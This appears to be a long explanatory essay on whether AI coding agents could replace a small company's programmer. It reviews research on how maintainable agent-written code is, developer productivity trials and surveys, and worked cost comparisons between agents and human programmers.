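Messy code matters to the payroll company only if it makes the next change slower or more likely to fail. Shaswat Patel, Hou and colleagues tested this in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026). They took 1,377 tasks from four benchmarks and turned each into two steps. First, they deleted the bodies of the functions involved in the task and had an agent write new ones. They kept the agent's version only if it passed every test the original passed and did not already solve the task. Then they gave the same agent the task twice, once starting from its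 own code and once from the human-written code. Only the starting code differed, so any consistent difference in the results must come from who wrote it.

Agents generally did worse when they started from code written by agents than from code written by humans. The largest drop was for GLM 4.7, a Chinese open-weight model, which solved 45.2 percent of the tasks in one benchmark when it started from human code and 32.0 percent when it started from its own. On the 406 tasks that the researchers could compare across all four models, GLM 4.7 solved 39 fewer with its own code, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and MiniMax M2.5 each solved 25 fewer, and GPT-5 solved the same number either way. The average loss was about 5.5 percentage points, and it was larger for refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does, than for fixing bugs.

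Patel and colleagues looked at 405 cases in which the agent succeeded from only one of the two starting points. The usual measures of messy code, in this case the complexity and length of the agent's first piece of code, didn't predict which one it would be. But it helped to know whether the agent's code handled bad input or errors differently from the human code, for example by returning an empty value where the human code would have stopped with an error. When it did, the odds that only the human starting point would lead to success were 1.83 times as high. At the payroll company, the old code might refuse to process a missing pension number while the new code treats it as zero, and the existing tests might not catch the difference.

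When the researchers had an LLM examine each failure, it linked the changed error handling to the failing test in only about a fifth of them. The researchers don't know what caused most of the rest.

### Is the problem messy code or unrepaired mistakes?

Pan, Zhang and colleagues came to a different conclusion in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* (October 2026). They built 100 sequences of three changes from the histories of 50 Python projects. In each sequence, an agent attempted the second and third changes twice, once starting from the developers' earlier changes and once from its own. The researchers tested five coding systems, including Claude Code, each with two models, GPT-5.6-Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for a total of 1,996 pairs of attempts.

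The agents' success rate was 5.6 percentage points lower when they started from their own earlier changes instead of the developers' code (95 percent confidence interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third. When the agents also had to keep everything from the earlier changes working, they succeeded on 33.6 percent of tasks with the developers' code and 19.6 percent with their own.

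Almost all of this came from the agent's earlier mistakes. In 68 percent of cases, the agent began a change with its code already failing tests from earlier changes, and only 1.9 percent of those attempts ended with every test passing. The old mistakes also interfered with new tasks. In one project, the agent wrote a text-reading function that lost the line endings when it split the text into lines. When the next task called for something similar, the agent found its own faulty code, copied the approach, and failed again. The same agent solved the task when it started from the developers' code.

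In the 647 cases where the agent's code passed all the earlier tests, the disadvantage disappeared. The agent completed the new task and kept the old features working 56.6 percent of the time when starting from its own code and 54.3 percent when starting from the developers'. After the researchers removed a few tasks that they couldn't check or that the agent had already solved by accident, the difference was 2.7 points in favour of the agent's code, with an interval from −0.5 to 6.1. When the agent succeeded from both starting points, it used about the same number of tokens.

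This is hard to reconcile with Patel and colleagues' result. They also compared only code that passed the existing tests, and still found a loss of about 5.5 points. The size of the changes may partly explain the difference. In Pan and colleagues' sequences, the developers' typical change altered 17 lines in a single file, while Patel and colleagues found the biggest losses in a benchmark where the second step involved about five files and 11 functions on average. Pan and colleagues also used newer models. And even with the developers' code, agents did much better on the cases in which agents' code had passed every earlier test, so those cases were easier than the rest. The October study gives good reason to think that correct agent code is a fine basis for the next small change, but it provides less evidence about a redesign.

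For the payroll company, the October result is encouraging if it holds up, because checking whether old features still work is much easier than checking whether code is well designed. The company can keep every test it has written and have the agent run them all after each change. The agents in the study couldn't do this because the researchers hid the tests. The agents also failed about half or more of their first tasks, so they had far more mistakes to carry into later tasks than a model that could replace Dana would.

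But tests don't catch everything. In another of Pan and colleagues' examples, the agent had to make an old scheduling program work with a newer version of Python. The developers fixed the problem throughout the file, while the agent fixed only the lines that the current task used. Both versions passed the tests for that change and the next one. Then the developers added code that relied on the wider fix, and eight of ten tests failed in the agent's version during a task unrelated to the original change. The payroll manager would have seen two successful changes and then a failure, with no sign that the first change had caused it.

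In September 2026, Coppola, Esposito and colleagues published a plan for a much larger comparison, *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*. It will study technical debt, the extra work that shortcuts taken now create later. They have published only their methods and hypotheses, not results. They intend to draw on 450 established open-source projects with about 628,000 recorded issues, return projects to the moment before a developer fixed an issue, have an agent fix it instead, and compare the two versions. They will use only changes from before 2021, so that AI tools can't have written the human versions, and will test three open-weight models, GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They expect debt to build up faster in the agents' versions.

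The study will cover years of project history, but the agents won't build on their own code. Each fix will start from what the human developers had written by then, and the researchers will add up the differences to estimate how the project would have developed. The study therefore can't show an agent copying its own earlier mistake, as one did in Pan and colleagues' example. The researchers will also measure debt mainly with automated ratings of the code, and neither Patel and colleagues nor Pan and colleagues found that such ratings predicted whether the next change would fail.

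### From a few changes to two years

The tests with results are all far shorter than a job.

| Study | Starting point | Longest sequence | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | An existing project | 20 rounds towards one known target | 20 models up to early 2026, including Claude Opus |
| Orlanski and colleagues | An empty folder | 8 steps | 15 models up to GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 |
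| Patel and colleagues | An existing project | 2 steps | Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5, GLM 4.7, MiniMax M2.5 |
| Pan and colleagues | An existing project | 3 changes | GPT-5.6-Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash |

At 1,000 tasks a year, Dana's replacement would complete 2,000 in two years, a hundred times as many as in the longest of these sequences. The results can't simply be extended that far. The loss that Pan and colleagues measured grew by 3.2 points from the second change to the third. At that rate, an agent that could solve half of its tasks when starting from the developers' code would solve none when starting from its own by about the seventeenth change. That's hard to believe, since people already use agents on projects for much longer than that, though with programmers watching. But two measurements aren't enough to show where the loss levels off.

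These studies may understate what today's best models can do, because none of them includes Fable 5.2 or any version of GPT-6. Most of the trouble in the October study came from failed tasks, so a model that fails less often should cause less of it. A model that completed each change correctly 99 percent of the time would get through three in a row about 97 percent of the time, compared with 24 percent for the best system in the October study. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well today's best models would maintain software, but they are a good guide to what to look for when somebody tries it.

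Whether the software gets worse over the years depends on how quickly mistakes go in and how quickly they come out. Suppose the agent introduces a new errors a year, and each year somebody finds and repairs a share r of all the errors in the software, including the new ones. The number remaining at the end of the year will eventually settle at

a(1 − r) / r

If the agent makes ten new errors a year and people find and repair half of all the errors in the software each year, the number left levels off at ten. If they repair only a tenth, it rises towards 90. If they repair none, it keeps growing. In all three cases, between five and ten errors would remain after the first year, so the payroll company couldn't tell from a good first year which case it was in.

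A live product gives its owner more chances to find errors than these tests gave the agents. Clients complain when their wages are wrong, and the manager can pass the complaint on. In the tests by Orlanski, Pan and their colleagues, no one told the agent that its earlier work was faulty. It also began each task in a new session, keeping only what was in the project's files. The results are therefore a poor measure of how an agent with a good memory and an attentive manager would do. Such an agent would at least have a chance to learn from its mistakes, though the podcaster Patel thinks models lack that ability.

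However, a live product changes for reasons that the tests mostly leave out. Programs depend on other people's software, which gets new versions and security fixes and sometimes loses support. Chen and colleagues chose only stretches of history in which a project's dependencies stayed the same, to make the tests easier to run. Pan and colleagues left out changes that only updated dependencies. Over two years, the payroll company might have to move to a new version of its database or send its figures to the tax office in a new format. Some of these changes break a program even if nobody has edited it, and Dana reads the announcements to find out when they will happen.

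## How much faster do programmers work with AI, and what does that show?

The tests of agents working alone are short and somewhat artificial. Researchers know more about programmers who use AI in their ordinary work, partly because they can run trials that randomly assign who may use AI or which tasks they may use it for. Without randomisation, programmers might look faster with AI because keen adopters are better programmers, or because people save AI for the tasks it does well.

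In an early study by GitHub's own researchers, 95 developers built a simple web server, and those who used GitHub's AI assistant, Copilot, finished 55 percent faster. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, call this the most repeated productivity number in the material they reviewed, though it comes from a single two-hour exercise. Studies of broader groups found smaller effects. In field experiments by Cui and colleagues at three organisations, developers with AI completed about 26 percent more tasks a week, and less experienced developers gained the most. If they worked the same hours, they spent about 21 percent less time per task. Both results are now dated, because those assistants couldn't carry out a whole task and mostly suggested code while a person typed.

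### The trial that found a slowdown

METR (2026) reports that in a study from the first half of 2025, experienced developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. The 16 developers chose 246 tasks from the to-do lists of open-source projects they already worked on, and METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

The developers didn't notice the slowdown and thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, so they were wrong by about 40 percentage points. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, attributes the error partly to their inexperience with AI. Kwa also found that the ten developers who had done tasks both with and without AI added somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code per task when they used it, which may have felt like faster progress.

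The slowdown is weak evidence about current agents. The gap between perceived and measured speed is still relevant, because much of the newer evidence is programmers' own estimates.

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, including agents such as Claude Code and Codex. The trial has data on more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom were also in the original trial.

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent output per hour |
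|---|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 times |
| Follow-up, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 times |
| Follow-up, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 times |

Both intervals from the follow-up include zero, so the data are compatible with no speedup. But the change among returning developers is large and suggests that the slowdown had ended by late 2025.

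METR's follow-up gives little support to the conjecture by Michels and colleagues that AI speeds up work on new code and helps less, or even hurts, on old and complicated code. If the conjecture were true, Dana at the payroll company would be harder to replace. METR recruited its new developers from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones, and they seem to have gained less than the returning developers. But the intervals overlap too much to refute the conjecture.

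### Who and what did the follow-up miss?

METR considers the follow-up data unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing. More developers than before declined to take part, because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30 to 50 percent said they had left some tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

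Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. Suppose Luis has ten tasks that would each take him ten hours by hand. An agent saves no time on eight of them but cuts the other two to an hour each. With the agent he needs 82 hours instead of 100, a saving of 18 percent. If he keeps those two tasks out of the trial, it will show no saving.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI, but it thinks the main reason for their reluctance was that they expected more from AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the unfinished tasks were the hardest, the measured average time without AI would be too short.

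Time also became harder to measure, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy, and had difficulty saying how long each task had taken them. A developer who starts two agents at nine and checks both at noon could record three hours for each task, although only three hours passed.

METR believes that the estimates are probably a lower bound and that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of that increase.

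In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the pseudonymous blogger TFD (2026) tried to estimate how much the missing data matter. AI reduced the time per task by 6 percent across the whole sample, by 12 percent on tasks where the developer had predicted a saving of at least an hour, and by 5 percent on the rest. Developers apparently had some idea which tasks AI would help with, even if they were poor judges of how much. The developer who gained most saved about 25 percent. TFD then assumed that half the data were missing and that the missing half resembled the cases with the largest savings, which raised the overall figure to about 20 percent. But if AI would have cut a missing task from 20 hours to two, TFD could not have inferred so large a saving from the tasks developers submitted.

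### When faster work is worth less

Even a perfect measurement of time saved could exaggerate an employer's gain, because people change which tasks they do when AI makes some of them faster. *Task Substitution and Uplift* (METR, 2026) distinguishes the gain on tasks people already did, the gain on tasks they take up because of AI, and the gain in the value of their work.

Suppose Luis used to spend a 40-hour week on repairs. With an agent, he does the same repairs in 30 hours and uses the other ten to build a dashboard that would have taken 80 hours by hand. Without AI, the week's output would have taken 120 hours, so he could say that he works three times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth only as much to the company as ten hours of his old repairs, his week's work is worth just 25% more than before.

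METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, about speed and value between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. The medians for value were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how METR phrased the question. The median answers by year were 1.3 times for March 2025, 2 times for March 2026 and a forecast of 2.5 times for March 2027.

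These are people's own estimates, from a sample that METR recruited largely through GitHub, academic directories and personal contacts. Only about 2 percent of those it emailed responded. METR's own employees, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value. It could see public results from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. The survey is still worth considering, because the developers missing from the follow-up trial may well have gained a lot.

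### Does a better model get more work done?

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) used a different design in November. Participants all had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning (further training) an AI model, so they couldn't choose tasks that suited AI. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, or Fable 5, which came out in June, so nobody had to work without AI.

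Participants using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those using Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. This is a large gain from a few months' progress, but it comes from a pilot with one task. The task also suited AI, because an agent can time the program after each change and immediately check whether it runs faster.

Evidence from everyday programming is less encouraging. On GitHub, programmers propose a change as a pull request, and merging it adds the change to the project. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) examines what happened to pull requests when a US export control directive cut off access to Fable 5. The ban began on 12 June, after developers had used the model for only three days, and lasted 19 days. Most developers switched to Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering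 tasks.

Hua compared 297 developers who had used Fable 5 with 8,908 who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The method, difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed. For example, if Fable 5 users' merge rate rose from 92 to 94 percent when they got access to the model, while the other group's rose from 91 to 92 percent, Hua would attribute one percentage point of the increase to Fable 5.

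The actual estimate was 1.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.4 to 4.3. Hua found that the merge rate changed by −0.9 points (−1.9 to 0.2) after five other model upgrades in 2026. Across six upgrades, developers who switched to the new model merged 2.4 percent more pull requests a week than those who didn't (−4.9 to 10.2 percent).

The merge rate had little room to rise. Before Fable 5 came out, its future users were already merging 92.7 percent of their pull requests within a week. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, Hua found that programmers had merged 95 percent of their own, usually without anybody else's approval. A merge therefore shows mainly that the programmer was satisfied. The merge rate might not change even if Fable 5 wrote better code or handled harder tasks.

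The weekly count doesn't have this ceiling, but it depends on how much work comes in. If the payroll company's clients report ten bugs a week, Luis will merge about ten repairs whichever model he uses, and a faster model will give him more free time. Hua's results therefore don't contradict METR's pilot, which measured the time people needed. They do show that an employer can't assume a higher benchmark score will lead to more finished changes.

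Many developers may also have found the older model good enough. Of the affected developers' pull requests, 82.3 percent named Fable 5 in its first three days, but only 26.9 percent did after the ban ended. Fable 5 costs twice as much per token as Opus 4.8, according to Michels and colleagues, so choosing the older model is reasonable if both can do the task.

Adopting an agent seems to make more difference than upgrading one. Pipeline Mag's *A Better Coding Model Didn't Get Developers More Work Merged* (2026), an AI-written article, describes a study of Microsoft's introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent in early 2026. Developers who adopted them merged about 24 percent more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for the four months of the study. Cui and colleagues found a similar gain, 26 percent, with much weaker tools, also by counting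 pull requests.

Some of the extra output creates work for other people. Michels and colleagues cite data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams from Faros AI, a company that sells tools for measuring engineering teams. By May 2026 individual developers were still producing more, but time spent reviewing changes, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all grown several times faster than output. Michels and colleagues report a 441 percent increase in review time. An employer who counted only the hours saved on coding would miss this extra work.

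### What has AI done for research at Anthropic?

Anthropic's staff can use its strongest models before anyone else, so they might gain more than most programmers. Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

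Kwa tried to work out how much more research eight times as much code would produce. The simplest version of the calculation uses a Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input. If researchers spent a share β of their time on coding before AI, and they now produce M times as much code but no more of anything else, their total output rises by a factor of

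U = M^β

If programmers spend half of their time coding and AI lets them write eight times as much code (M = 8), their output (U) would rise to about 2.8 times its original level. With the 29 percent that SAP's developers reported spending on coding, the same increase in code would raise output to only 1.8 times its original level.

The formula assumes that extra code can partly replace other work, such as deciding which experiments to run. If it couldn't, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could at most double their code output before the other work held them back. The eightfold rise therefore suggests either that code can replace some of that work or that much of the new code has little value. Kwa gives examples of barely useful code from METR, where people have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. AI might also use more lines to do the same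 thing. If it uses 1.83 times as many, the real increase in code is 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a 1.84- to 2.08-fold gain in output.

Kwa's central estimate is a gain of about 2.5 times, but others at METR disagree with it. In March, researchers at Anthropic had themselves reported a median gain of four times.

A small METR team later spent eleven weeks at Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times, according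 to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which its models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled, AI alone would then have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

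Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic and that its team had not expected a substantial acceleration. This makes it less likely that bias explains METR's conclusion.

The pace of a company's research also differs from the output of each researcher, because research depends on computing power as well as people. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. By that formula, researchers would have to be about 2.9 times as productive to raise the pace 1.8 times without more computing power. This is close to Kwa's estimate, though both figures depend on uncertain assumptions.

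The assessment is good evidence that AI can save a lot of labour at a company that builds it. It is weaker evidence that AI can replace programmers, because Anthropic's engineers still direct the models and review their code. It also gives little evidence of how much a payroll company would gain, since Anthropic's work includes many experiments whose results a program can score.

### Could the programmer leave?

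All these studies measure what programmers produce with AI, so they are useful evidence of how much labour it saves. If ten programmers each need 18 percent less time, they can do their old work in the hours that 8.2 programmers would have needed before, though their employer need not cut any jobs.

A speedup can't remove the last programmer in the same way. If an agent made Dana ten times as fast, she would still need four hours to do a 40-hour week's work. The payroll company might hire a contractor for those hours, but the contractor would also be a programmer.

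The size of the speedup also doesn't show whether the remaining hours require a programmer. Suppose a week's work used to take Luis 40 hours, and now an agent does it while he spends ten hours reading its changes. He may be catching a serious mistake every week that the payroll manager would have missed, or the changes may already be correct. He works four times as fast in either case, but if he stopped reading, wages would go wrong only in the first.

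To find out whether an agent can replace a programmer, researchers would need a group in which somebody who can't program directs the agent, and none of these trials had one. For the same reason, the slowdown in METR's 2025 trial doesn't show that an agent can't replace a programmer. An agent could finish a task correctly in ten minutes and still slow a developer down if the developer then spent three hours checking the work.

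The developers who refused to work without AI showed that they depend on it, but that doesn't mean it can do their job. An accountant might turn down a job that banned spreadsheets, even though a spreadsheet can't do the accounts by itself. Some developers may also just enjoy using AI. One from METR's original trial hesitated to return because "I really like using AI!" In METR's survey, the median respondent would have given up 29 percent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month, but METR considers this weak evidence of the tools' value, partly because most of the benefit goes to the employer.

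The refusals do affect what an employer should compare, because programmers who will work without AI are becoming hard to find, even for a trial that pays $50 an hour. To decide whether to replace Dana, the payroll company should compare the agent working alone with Dana using the same agent.

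## When is it cheaper to replace a programmer than to equip one?

An employer can compare an agent with a programmer by working out what each finished change costs. MIT Technology Review recommends judging coding agents by their cost per merged pull request, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Coding Agents Drive Up Token Costs* (2026). This is a company's total spending on AI-assisted development divided by the number of changes that pass review. The magazine would track defects and rework separately, but including their cost makes the comparison easier.

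### The cost of one accepted change

Let c be the model's cost per attempt, r the hours of supervision per attempt, w the hourly cost of a programmer, and p the share of attempts that the company accepts. An accepted change then takes 1/p attempts on average. Let h be the hours a programmer would need without the model, and D the cost of a defect that gets through. If f is the share of the model's accepted changes that contain such a defect, and g is the programmer's share, the model is cheaper when

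(c + r·w)/p + f·D < h·w + g·D

Suppose a new pension report would take Luis eight hours by hand, and his time costs $100 an hour. Each attempt by an agent costs $40, needs an hour and a half of his supervision, and has a 60 percent chance of being acceptable. Defects get through in 5 percent of the agent's changes and 3 percent of Luis's.

| | Defect costs $5,000 | Defect costs $50,000 |
|---|---|---|
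| Agent supervised by Luis | $567 | $2,817 |
| Luis by hand | $950 | $2,300 |

The agent is cheaper if a defect costs less than about $24,000. A wrong column in one client's report would probably cost less, but a wrong tax calculation for several hundred firms could easily cost more.

Even when the agent is cheaper, Luis spends 2.5 hours on each accepted change. The agent saves him more than two-thirds of his time but doesn't replace him, because a programmer still has to do the remaining work.

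The formula assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. Agents often fail repeatedly at the same task, so Luis might do better to let the agent try once and do the work himself if it fails. Each change would then take him 4.7 hours on average, and the total cost would be $720 if each defect costs $5,000. But the formula also includes the cost of a new specification for every attempt. If one hour of the supervision goes into a specification that Luis can reuse, the cost before defects falls from $317 to $250.

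### What would removing the programmer save?

These figures compare a programmer who has an agent with one who doesn't. If the company replaced the programmer, the payroll manager, whose time costs $60 an hour, would have to supervise the agent. If she needed as many hours and attempts as Luis, supervision would cost $150 per accepted change instead of $250.

If each defect costs $5,000, giving Luis an agent saves $383 per change, and replacing him with the manager saves at most another $100. Two extra defects per hundred changes would cancel that $100, as would two per thousand if each defect cost $50,000.

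The comparison changes for a company with a single programmer, because employers usually pay a salary rather than by the hour. At eight hours each, 250 such changes would fill Dana's year and cost $200,000 at the same hourly rate. With the agent, they would take 625 hours, but the company would still pay the whole salary if it had no other work for Dana.

| Who supervises the agent | Cost of people's time | Agent fees | Total before defects |
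|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, full time | $200,000 | $17,000 | $217,000 |
| A contractor at $150 an hour | $94,000 | $17,000 | $110,000 |
| The payroll manager | $37,500 | $17,000 | $54,000 |

Replacing Dana with the manager would now save $162,500 a year, or $650 per change. That would cover 13 extra defects per hundred changes, at $5,000 each. A small employer with steady work therefore has a much stronger reason to try replacement than a large team that can always find other work for Luis. The small employer could also get most of the saving by using the contractor, who is a programmer.

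### What do agents and programmers cost?

Software developers in the US earned an average of $71.20 an hour, or $148,100 a year, in May 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Computer programmers averaged $50.56 an hour. These figures leave out benefits. *When AI Costs More Than the Engineer* (Tunguz, 2026) puts the full cost of a senior engineer at $224,000 a year, or about $108 an hour. Luis's $100 is therefore realistic for a developer but probably too high for Dana. At $70 an hour, the agent's advantage in the $5,000 case would shrink from $383 to $218.

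Agents cost far less than engineers. Anthropic says Claude Code costs companies an average of about $13 per developer per active day, or $150 to $250 a month, and that 90 percent of users stay below $30 a day. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave averages of $6 a day and $50 to $60 a month. At $200 a month, an agent adds about 1 percent to the cost of Tunguz's senior engineer, so it pays for itself if it makes the engineer about 1 percent more productive.

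An agent that did most of a programmer's work would cost more than these averages. CloudZero, which sells software for managing cloud costs, estimates that one long session costs $5 to $15 at per-token prices. Anthropic says teams of agents use about seven times as many tokens as an ordinary session, so a team's long session would cost $35 to $105. The $40 in the example is near the low end of the range for a team and above the range for a single agent.

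Falling token prices don't necessarily make a task cheaper, because agents have also started to use more tokens. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites an analysis that found a 600-fold cumulative fall in the price of using models. But *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) reports that coding agents' average use rose from 41,000 tokens per request in March 2026 to 118,000 in October. Nimbalyst's *Claude Code Pricing for Engineering Teams (2026 Guide)* (2026) gives a price of $5 per million tokens for text that Claude Opus 4.7 reads and $25 for text it writes. Even if every token were charged at the lower price, the average request would have risen from about 21 cents to 59 cents, before any discount for text the model has already processed. An agent may make dozens of requests during one task.

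People's time usually costs more than the tokens. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* estimates that specifying a medium-sized feature takes 45 to 90 minutes, which is $75 to $150 of Luis's time, and that a senior engineer spends two to four hours on an urgent repair. In the example, each accepted change would take $250 of supervision even if the agent were free. Halving the agent's fees would save $33 per change, while raising its acceptance rate from 60 to 80 percent would save $79. A more expensive model is therefore often the better choice if it succeeds more frequently.

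### When the AI bill rivals the salary

Some companies spend far more than Anthropic's averages. *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) calculates AI spending per employee from payments made by customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending. The top 1 percent of firms spent about $7,450 per employee a month, the top 10 percent $611, and the median firm $11.38. By July the top 1 percent were spending about the same, $7,400, according to PYMNTS's *Corporate America's Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI*.

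Tunguz writes that the top 1 percent of firms spend $89,000 a year on AI per engineer, or 40 percent of a senior engineer's full cost. This appears to be Ramp's monthly figure multiplied by 12, but Ramp divided spending among all employees, not just engineers. If only half of a firm's employees are engineers and they account for all the AI spending, the firm spends about $179,000 per engineer, or 80 percent of the full cost.

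Some AI bills also reportedly exceed salaries. Landymore (2026), in *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It'd Cost Them*, quotes Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at Nvidia, as saying that his team's computing costs were "far beyond the costs of the employees". His team works on deep learning, so its computing bill probably includes experiments on AI models as well as help with coding. Max Linder, a software engineer in Stockholm, said he probably spent more than his salary on Claude. Some heavy users ran up bills of more than $150,000 in a month.

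Such bills leave out how much work the agents did, so they don't show that agents are more expensive than programmers. In the $5,000 case, the agent would stay cheaper than Luis working by hand until its fees rose from $40 to $270 per attempt. But the bills matter for a company that keeps its programmers and gives them agents. If it spends $89,000 on AI for an engineer who costs $224,000, the engineer has to produce about 40 percent more to cover the expense. The 22 percent gain that METR estimated for its returning developers in late 2025 would cover about $49,000 of the $89,000.

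Many companies have started to limit their AI spending. Uber used up its 2026 AI budget by April and then capped spending at $1,500 per employee a month, about 8 percent of a senior engineer's cost. Meta and AT&T have also introduced caps, and Amazon dropped a leaderboard that ranked employees by AI use (Constantin, 2026, *Tokenminimizing*). Other companies send only the hardest requests to the most expensive models, according to The Information's *Cognition's Plan to Limit Tokenmaxxing to the Most Efficient Engineers*.

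The research firm Gartner predicts that AI coding will cost more than the average developer's salary by 2028 (Constantin, *AI coding costs could top developer salaries by 2028*, 2026). The average US developer earns about $12,300 a month, so the spending that Anthropic reports, $150 to $250 a month, would have to rise 49- to 82-fold. Even if it quadrupled in each of the next two years, it would reach only $2,400 to $4,000 a month. The prediction is more plausible for heavy users, or for countries where developers earn much less.

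### Are today's prices subsidised?

If AI companies sell their models at a loss, an employer that replaced a programmer because of today's prices might regret it later. Landymore (2026) argues in *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending* that the companies effectively subsidise tokens to attract customers.

Subscriptions seem to give heavy users a discount. CloudZero estimates that a developer who regularly runs long agent sessions would pay $250 to $700 or more a month at per-token prices, while Anthropic's largest individual subscription costs $200. But CloudZero considers subscriptions unsuitable for automated work, so a company replacing Dana with an agent would probably pay by the token.

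There is less reason to think that per-token prices are below the cost of running the models. Sacra, a private-company research firm, reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on compute and infrastructure. The ratio would be higher if it counted only the spending on answering customers' requests. It was 2.08 the quarter before, and Anthropic attributed the fall mainly to expensive short-term compute. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, but also commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, which Anthropic will need a great deal of future revenue to pay for.

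OpenAI's finances look worse. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that OpenAI's 2025 accounts show costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Those costs cover far more than answering paying customers' requests, so they don't show that each request loses money. But if prices had to rise 2.6-fold to cover all costs, the agent in the example would cost $104 per attempt. An accepted change with $5,000 defects would then cost $673 instead of $567, still well below $950. Higher prices would matter most where agents use many tokens with little human supervision, as they would if they replaced programmers.

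### What does cheaper software do to headcount?

An employer that needs fewer programmer hours for each piece of software might cut jobs or order more software. The software engineer Kent Beck observes that economics gives contradictory answers, because machines substitute for programmers but also make more programs cheap enough to be worth writing. The second effect is an example of the Jevons paradox, named after an economist who observed in 1865 that using a resource more efficiently can increase its total consumption.

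Which effect is larger depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage rise in the quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. Let A be the factor by which output per programmer rises, and e the elasticity. If employers pass on all the savings, the price of software falls to 1/A of its old level, and customers buy Aᵉ times as much. Each programmer now produces A times as much, so the number of programmers needed changes by a factor of

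Aᵉ / A = Aᵉ⁻¹

The number of programmers stays the same when the elasticity e is 1, rises when e is higher and falls when it is lower. If AI took over all of the SAP developers' coding, debugging and test running, A would reach its maximum of 2.14. There would then be 32 percent fewer programmers if e were 0.5 and 46 percent more if e were 1.5.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that prices fall by the same percentage as the cost of programming. Customers also pay for servers, sales staff and profits. If programmers' pay is half of the price and nothing else gets cheaper, a rise in A to 2.14 lowers the price by only 27 percent. The price also falls by 27 percent if programming is the only cost but employers keep half of the savings.

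| Elasticity | Programmers needed if price falls by 53% | Programmers needed if price falls by 27% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32% fewer | 45% fewer |
| 1 | No change | 36% fewer |
| 1.5 | 46% more | 26% fewer |
| 2.5 | 213% more | 1% more |

An elasticity above 1 is therefore not enough to protect programmers' jobs. The formula also assumes that wages stay the same, that the elasticity doesn't change as software gets cheaper, and that programmers using AI write all the additional software.

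### How elastic is the demand for software?

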